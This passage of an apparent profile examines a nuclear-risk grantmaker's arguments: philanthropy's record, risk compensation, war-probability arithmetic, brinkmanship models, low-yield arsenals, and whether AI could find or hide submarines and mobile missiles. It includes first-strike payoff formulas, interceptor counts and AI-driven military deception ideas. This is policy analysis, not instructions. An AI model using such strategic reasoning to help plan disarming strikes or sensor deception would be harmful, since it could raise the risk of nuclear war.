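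An evaluation of MacArthur's own grants is the closest thing to an outside test. In its last years in the field, MacArthur made a large bet on reducing the world's use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear bombs. The evaluators saw no clear path from that work to the results MacArthur wanted. In a discussion under Todd's post, one donor adviser recalled that a minority of the experts he consulted thought MacArthur had left the field because it had achieved too little for the money it spent.

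Christian Ruhl, a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, replied that the evaluation covered only the bet on nuclear materials, and that the evaluators had warned against applying it to the whole field. He understood that MacArthur left because of internal politics and changing priorities. Ruhl funds nuclear work himself, so he has an interest in the answer, but the evaluators' warning supports him on the main point. The warning also means that the evaluation can't be used as evidence for the kind of work Longview prefers.

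Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* relies more on history. It cites the philanthropically supported Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped shape the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. It also cites the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Nunn-Lugar is the better example because donors had funded work that became a specific proposal just as the Soviet Union collapsed. But both are successes chosen from decades of grants, so they don't show how often grants succeed.

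Ruhl has also estimated that doubling the $32.1 million that philanthropists spent on nuclear risk in 2021 would save a life for every $1,550 of the extra money, or about 20,700 lives in total. Vasco Grilo, who cited the estimate in the same discussion, calculated that this was about three times as cost-effective as the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell, but hundreds of times less cost-effective than campaigns for chicken welfare. Ruhl's figure depends on guesses about how likely a war is and how much a grant changes that, so nobody can check it against observed results.

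Grilo also objected that philanthropy supplies only about 1% of all spending on nuclear risk, so MacArthur's exit barely changed the total. Todd answered that some work depends on donors, such as lobbying and developing proposals that would be less credible if they came from a particular government. His answer is persuasive for unofficial talks between rivals, but a government could pay for much of the technical research.

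The consortium's members know that success is hard to measure. James McKeon, a program officer at Carnegie, told Axios (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025) that every day without nuclear use could count as a success, but that the funders wanted something more specific. They would need a more specific measure because nuclear weapons would have gone unused on those days with or without most of the grants.

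The funders' stricter *Second Call for Proposals* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) requires applicants to name the decision-makers they hope to influence and the change in behavior they expect, and to explain how that change would lower the risk. The funders give low priority to publications and meetings without such a plan. This requirement should weed out weak projects, but it tests an applicant's reasoning before the work starts, so evidence about results has to come later.

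Longview's program has recovered from the loss of the Future Fund's money. It expanded in late 2025 and now has four grantmakers, including Gentzel and Robichaud. Money remains scarce across the field, where philanthropists spend about $45 million a year. In its first round, the consortium could fund only about 8% of the $68 million in proposals it considered promising. Its second call, for grants of $50,000 to $1 million, closed on May 29, 2026, and decisions are expected in late fall or winter.

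## His arguments about nuclear risk and AI

Gentzel's main argument about nuclear war is that attempts to make it less likely can lead rivals to behave more dangerously, but that some measures still reduce the risk overall. He made this case in *Countering Competitive Risk Compensation*, a November 2023 article for the Washington think tank CSIS. He and Matthew Southey later presented it to general readers in *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, an article in The Latecomer that cites forecasts from May 2024.

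In both pieces, risk means probability multiplied by consequence. A 10% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a 50% chance of losing $20, because the expected loss is $10 either way. A measure that makes nuclear war less likely can therefore increase the risk if it also makes a war much worse.

Gentzel and Southey imagine a switch that makes every nuclear weapon a hundred times stronger or a hundred times weaker. Stronger weapons would do more damage, but leaders would be less willing to use them. Weaker ones would still be far more powerful than conventional bombs, and a leader in a crisis might be tempted to use them. If the weaker weapons cut the damage from a war to a tenth, for example, the risk would fall only if the likelihood of war rose less than tenfold.

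### How rivals respond

Risk compensation is the tendency to act more dangerously once a risk has fallen, which offsets some or all of the reduction. Gentzel and Southey give the example of football helmets, which may at first have increased fatal injuries because protected players learned to make contact with their heads. National leaders also have goals besides safety. If a country pulls its troops back from a border to calm a rival, the rival may invade.

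Gentzel's most detailed historical case is NATO's answer to the Soviet SS-20 missile. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate deep cuts in intermediate-range missiles on both sides, and threatened to deploy better ones if the talks failed. The Soviets had reason to accept, because they believed one of the new missiles, the Pershing II, could hit Moscow with minimal warning. But Soviet and East German intelligence spent heavily on turning Western peace groups against NATO's plan. Gentzel thinks the prospect of stopping the missiles without giving anything up made delay more attractive to Soviet negotiators. A treaty came four years after NATO deployed its missiles.

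He claims only that NATO's approach "plausibly backfired", and grants that years of activist pressure probably helped produce the final agreement. Nobody can know how quickly the two sides would have settled without that pressure, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

A related problem, the security dilemma, arises when one country's defensive measures make another feel less safe. A missile defense too weak to stop a rival's full attack might still stop the few missiles the rival had left after a surprise strike, so the rival may see the defense as preparation for such a strike. Gentzel cites the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after which Russia, China and North Korea raced to build nuclear systems that could defeat American defenses.

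The stability-instability paradox is that nuclear deterrence makes a major war between nuclear powers less likely but makes smaller conflicts safer to start. Gentzel sees this in the skirmishes between India and Pakistan and in the war in Ukraine. He also uses the paradox to explain why China opposes some safety measures, which it believes would let others provoke it more safely.

Gentzel also warns against judging a crisis only by its immediate danger. If the United States had not confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba in 1962, the two countries might have spent decades with missiles in Cuba and Turkey that could reach their capitals quickly. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at about one in three. If he was right, the missiles would have had to add about 1.3 percentage points of risk every year for 30 years to be as dangerous as the confrontation.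 That is possible, but it is a large increase. Gentzel and Southey concede that an earlier, calmer negotiation would have been better than either confronting the Soviet Union or accepting the missiles.

### The odds of a war

Gentzel compares a 2% and a 0.1% chance of nuclear war per year to show how much small differences matter. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 80 years, the chance is about 80% at 2% per year and about 8% at 0.1% per year.

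He adds that this 20-fold difference could be "historically invisible". When he wrote, the world had gone 78 years without nuclear weapons being used in war. The chance of that is about 21% at the higher rate, 2% a year, and 92% at the lower. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should therefore put about 82% on the lower one. Even 150 years without nuclear war, which the world would reach in 2095, wouldn't rule out the higher rate, because there would be nearly a 5% chance of it at that rate.

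Gentzel warns against compounding yearly odds to make a forecast, because conditions change over decades. He and Southey add that the years aren't independent, since each year without nuclear use may strengthen the taboo against it. They report that prediction markets in May 2024 gave a 20% chance of a nuclear detonation, other than a test, by 2035. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, but the figure includes accidental and unauthorized detonations, so the chance of war alone would be lower.

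In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett instead build up the total probability from 14 interrelated scenarios, including false alarms and conventional wars that escalate. Each scenario needs its own uncertain estimate, but the method shows which path to war a safety measure is supposed to block.

### Are safety measures futile?

Gentzel quotes a game-theoretic claim that the risk of accidental escalation is "independent of position, posture, command, control, and technology." If that claim is true, most efforts to reduce the risk are pointless.

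Some models treat a crisis as a contest in which each side lets the danger grow until one gives in. Nalebuff (1986) developed an early one in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*. In such a contest, safety measures could fail to reduce the total risk. For example, a leader might accept a total risk of up to 10% to win a dispute. If each day of the crisis carries a 2% chance of war, the leader can hold out for about five days. If better warning systems cut the daily chance to 1%, the leader can hold out for about ten days, and the total risk is the same as before.

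Gentzel replies that leaders can make this adjustment only if they notice the change, benefit from exploiting it, and have a way to do so. He accepts that competition can weaken or even cancel many, but not all, safety measures.

He doesn't offer a formal model, but other researchers' models support him against the strongest version of the claim. The political scientist Robert Powell points out that military strength plays almost no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because theorists exclude it by assumption. Schram drops that assumption in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. In his model, conventional forces affect how long a conflict lasts, and therefore the chance that it turns nuclear by accident.

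Kenkel and Schram (2024) give a numerical example in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*. A defending country can respond cautiously, which keeps 40% of the disputed prize at a 5% risk of war, or boldly, which keeps 75% at a 20% risk. If the whole prize is worth 1, a country that would lose 2 in a war does better with caution, and a country that would lose only 1 does better with boldness. This matches the contest of nerves, in which the country that fears war less takes the bigger risk.

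They then add the burden of acting, such as running a blockade or arming an ally, and make war less damaging for both countries. For the country that fears war less, the burden is now 0.1 for the cautious response and 0.4 for the bold one, so it chooses caution. For the other country, the burdens are 0.45 and 0.5, a smaller difference, so it chooses the bold response and runs the bigger risk. What a country can do short of nuclear war therefore affects how much nuclear risk it takes. This shows that the futility result depends on what a model leaves out, though not that any of Gentzel's proposals would work.

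Reiter (2025) rejects the premise in *Brinkmanship*, arguing that states don't deliberately run the risk of an accidental war because leaders want to keep the choice of whether to fight. If he is right, leaders should welcome many safety measures rather than treat them as a reason to act more aggressively.

### His remedies and their dangers

Gentzel suggests secret plans for de-escalating a war, because a rival can't exploit a safety measure it doesn't know about. Even a visible measure may help for a while if the rival's intelligence agencies are looking elsewhere or its bureaucracy reacts slowly. He concedes that secrecy can frighten a rival into preparing for things that don't exist. Secrecy would also make such plans very hard for anyone outside the government to evaluate.

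Gentzel also wants threats to target what leaders value instead of civilians. Precise weapons could put a particular building or military vehicle at risk without destroying a city. He thinks such weapons might eventually make it possible to sustain deterrence with war plans that are hundreds to thousands of times less destructive than the alternatives.

In a forum comment, he wrote that he tended to favor redundant, accurate arsenals of low-yield weapons such as neutron bombs, which kill mainly through radiation. He thought they would strengthen deterrence while removing most of the danger of long-term radiation and of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. But he added that the proposal could be "very destabilizing" and that there might be better options.

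Low-yield arsenals seem to me the riskiest of Gentzel's ideas, because reducing the deaths in a nuclear war also makes starting one easier. Pimpale (2026) estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that accurate, low-yield weapons could cut the deaths from a disarming first strike from millions to tens of thousands, and warns that governments have been willing to start wars on that scale. A leader who fears such a strike may also launch early rather than lose the weapons. Gentzel and Southey acknowledge this pressure, and Gentzel says the transition to less destructive deterrents would need great caution.

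Gentzel and Southey discuss an alternative that would threaten conventional forces and war industry but spare leaders and nuclear weapons, which would reduce the pressure to launch early. However, attacks on industry would still harm huge numbers of civilians, and leaders could continue the war without being in direct danger.

Gentzel's other main remedy is to offer cooperation while threatening to compete if the rival refuses. He and Southey credit the Reagan administration with doing this in the late Cold War, when it pursued mutual disarmament but showed that it could continue the arms race if necessary. They concede that Reagan's early talk of an "Evil Empire" fed Soviet fears of a surprise attack.

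This is much the same strategy as NATO's 1979 offer, which Gentzel uses as a warning. The difference seems to be whether the rival believed the threat. Soviet leaders could at first hope that Western protest would stop the missiles, but by the late 1980s they knew they couldn't win an arms race. Gentzel notes that democratic leaders suffer politically for backing down, which makes their threats more believable unless an influence operation turns the public against them. His work on AI-written propaganda at OpenAI is therefore directly relevant to this remedy.

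He also sees a role for private philanthropy in looking for neglected ways to protect people, which governments and defense companies have little reason to fund. He had a professional interest in this conclusion, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on that interest.

### Can AI find hidden weapons?

A country deters a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back afterward. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would benefit the attacker. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking, the gain from success must exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Ignoring *I*, an attacker with a 10% chance of success must gain more than nine times the damage from retaliation, while one with a 90% chance must gain more than a ninth of it.

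AI could raise π by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive by staying hidden. But it could also help hide them, and Gentzel wrote on the forum that he was unsure whether technology decisively favors the side that searches. He mentioned a "fog of war machine" that could simulate an opponent's sensors and work out how best to hide nuclear forces from them.

The term goes back at least to *Military Deception* (2019), an essay that Geist and Blumenthal, researchers at the think tank RAND, wrote for a call for ideas from the NSCAI, the AI commission where Gentzel worked. They described a method in which one AI system makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and both improve through the competition. Militaries could use it to imitate the sensor readings of real weapons, then add decoys and false radio traffic until an enemy can't make sense of what it sees. The hiding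 side has an advantage because it can study its own forces fully, while the searching side has to learn from incomplete and possibly false data.

Gentzel and Southey hope that better concealment would let countries safely keep fewer weapons, though they note that a country afraid of being outsmarted might still build more. Geist and Blumenthal were less optimistic, expecting "a more jittery world" in which even honest efforts at transparency might look like deception. That could make arms control harder, because countries that agree to cut their arsenals usually want a way to check each other's numbers.

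Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a large lead in AI could favor the side that searches, because the main obstacle so far has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the defender has the cost advantage. The same savings could pay for radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines and laser satellites that detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface.

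Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment took the opposite view in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. According to a summary of the episode, an attacker would have to find every submarine at once in a vast, noisy ocean. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each of five submarines, it would have a 59% chance of finding them all. Countries can also protect mobile missiles with decoys and tunnels or by moving them at night.

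By Pimpale's own account, submarines are hard to find and track. The radar method works only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and neither can follow a submarine continuously. Underwater drones might be able to, but they still have trouble operating on their own.

Mobile launchers may be easier targets than submarines. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would already know where they are. Once the launchers disperse, satellites and AI image analysis could find most of them, but defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. An attacker would also have to stop any missiles that survived. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this, each with about a 55% chance of success, so it could expect to stop about 24 missiles. For now, the evidence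 favors submarines staying hidden, but Pimpale's argument about falling costs gives reason to think this could change.

Countries may react to AI that could help find their nuclear missiles long before the technology works. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of over 100 Chinese studies found this fear among military researchers. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. That would leave less time to catch a false alarm.

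### Questions for new researchers

Alongside his job at Longview Philanthropy, Gentzel is a mentor for MATS, a program that pairs research fellows with mentors. He has also proposed two MATS research projects on such fears. The project descriptions are undated and set out questions rather than findings.

One topic is whether a country might escalate a conflict because it believes a rival is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. A government that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has a reason to act sooner, even if it is wrong about the rival's progress.

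Gentzel also asks how to protect leaders from AI-enabled manipulation, which decision processes most need protection, and how institutions can stay true to their aims as they defer to AI judgment. These questions extend his work on influence operations from mass audiences to the few people who could start a war.

Another question is how to improve Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter a country from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests why someone might want such a threat. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, but in the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so even the prospect of a much worse one gives neither side more reason to wait.

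A believable threat of sabotage might supply that reason. But Pimpale, who discusses sabotage without mentioning MAIM, thinks it would work only before the leader's advantage became overwhelming, and that physical attacks on data centers or researchers would probably start a war. A government would therefore have to act early, while still uncertain how dangerous the rival's project was.

Gentzel's broadest questions concern bargaining between states, political coalitions or AI companies with incompatible values. He starts from "Rationalist Explanations for War", which argues that two states may fight even when both would prefer a settlement, because each has a reason to misrepresent its strength and neither can credibly promise to keep a deal. He asks what could help when each side also has rational grounds for its beliefs, but distrust and limited attention keep it from learning the truth.

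He also asks how those who defend large populations can avoid being exploited for their caution. In the CSIS article, he had warned that if one side seems more desperate to reduce risk, it invites the other to demand concessions.
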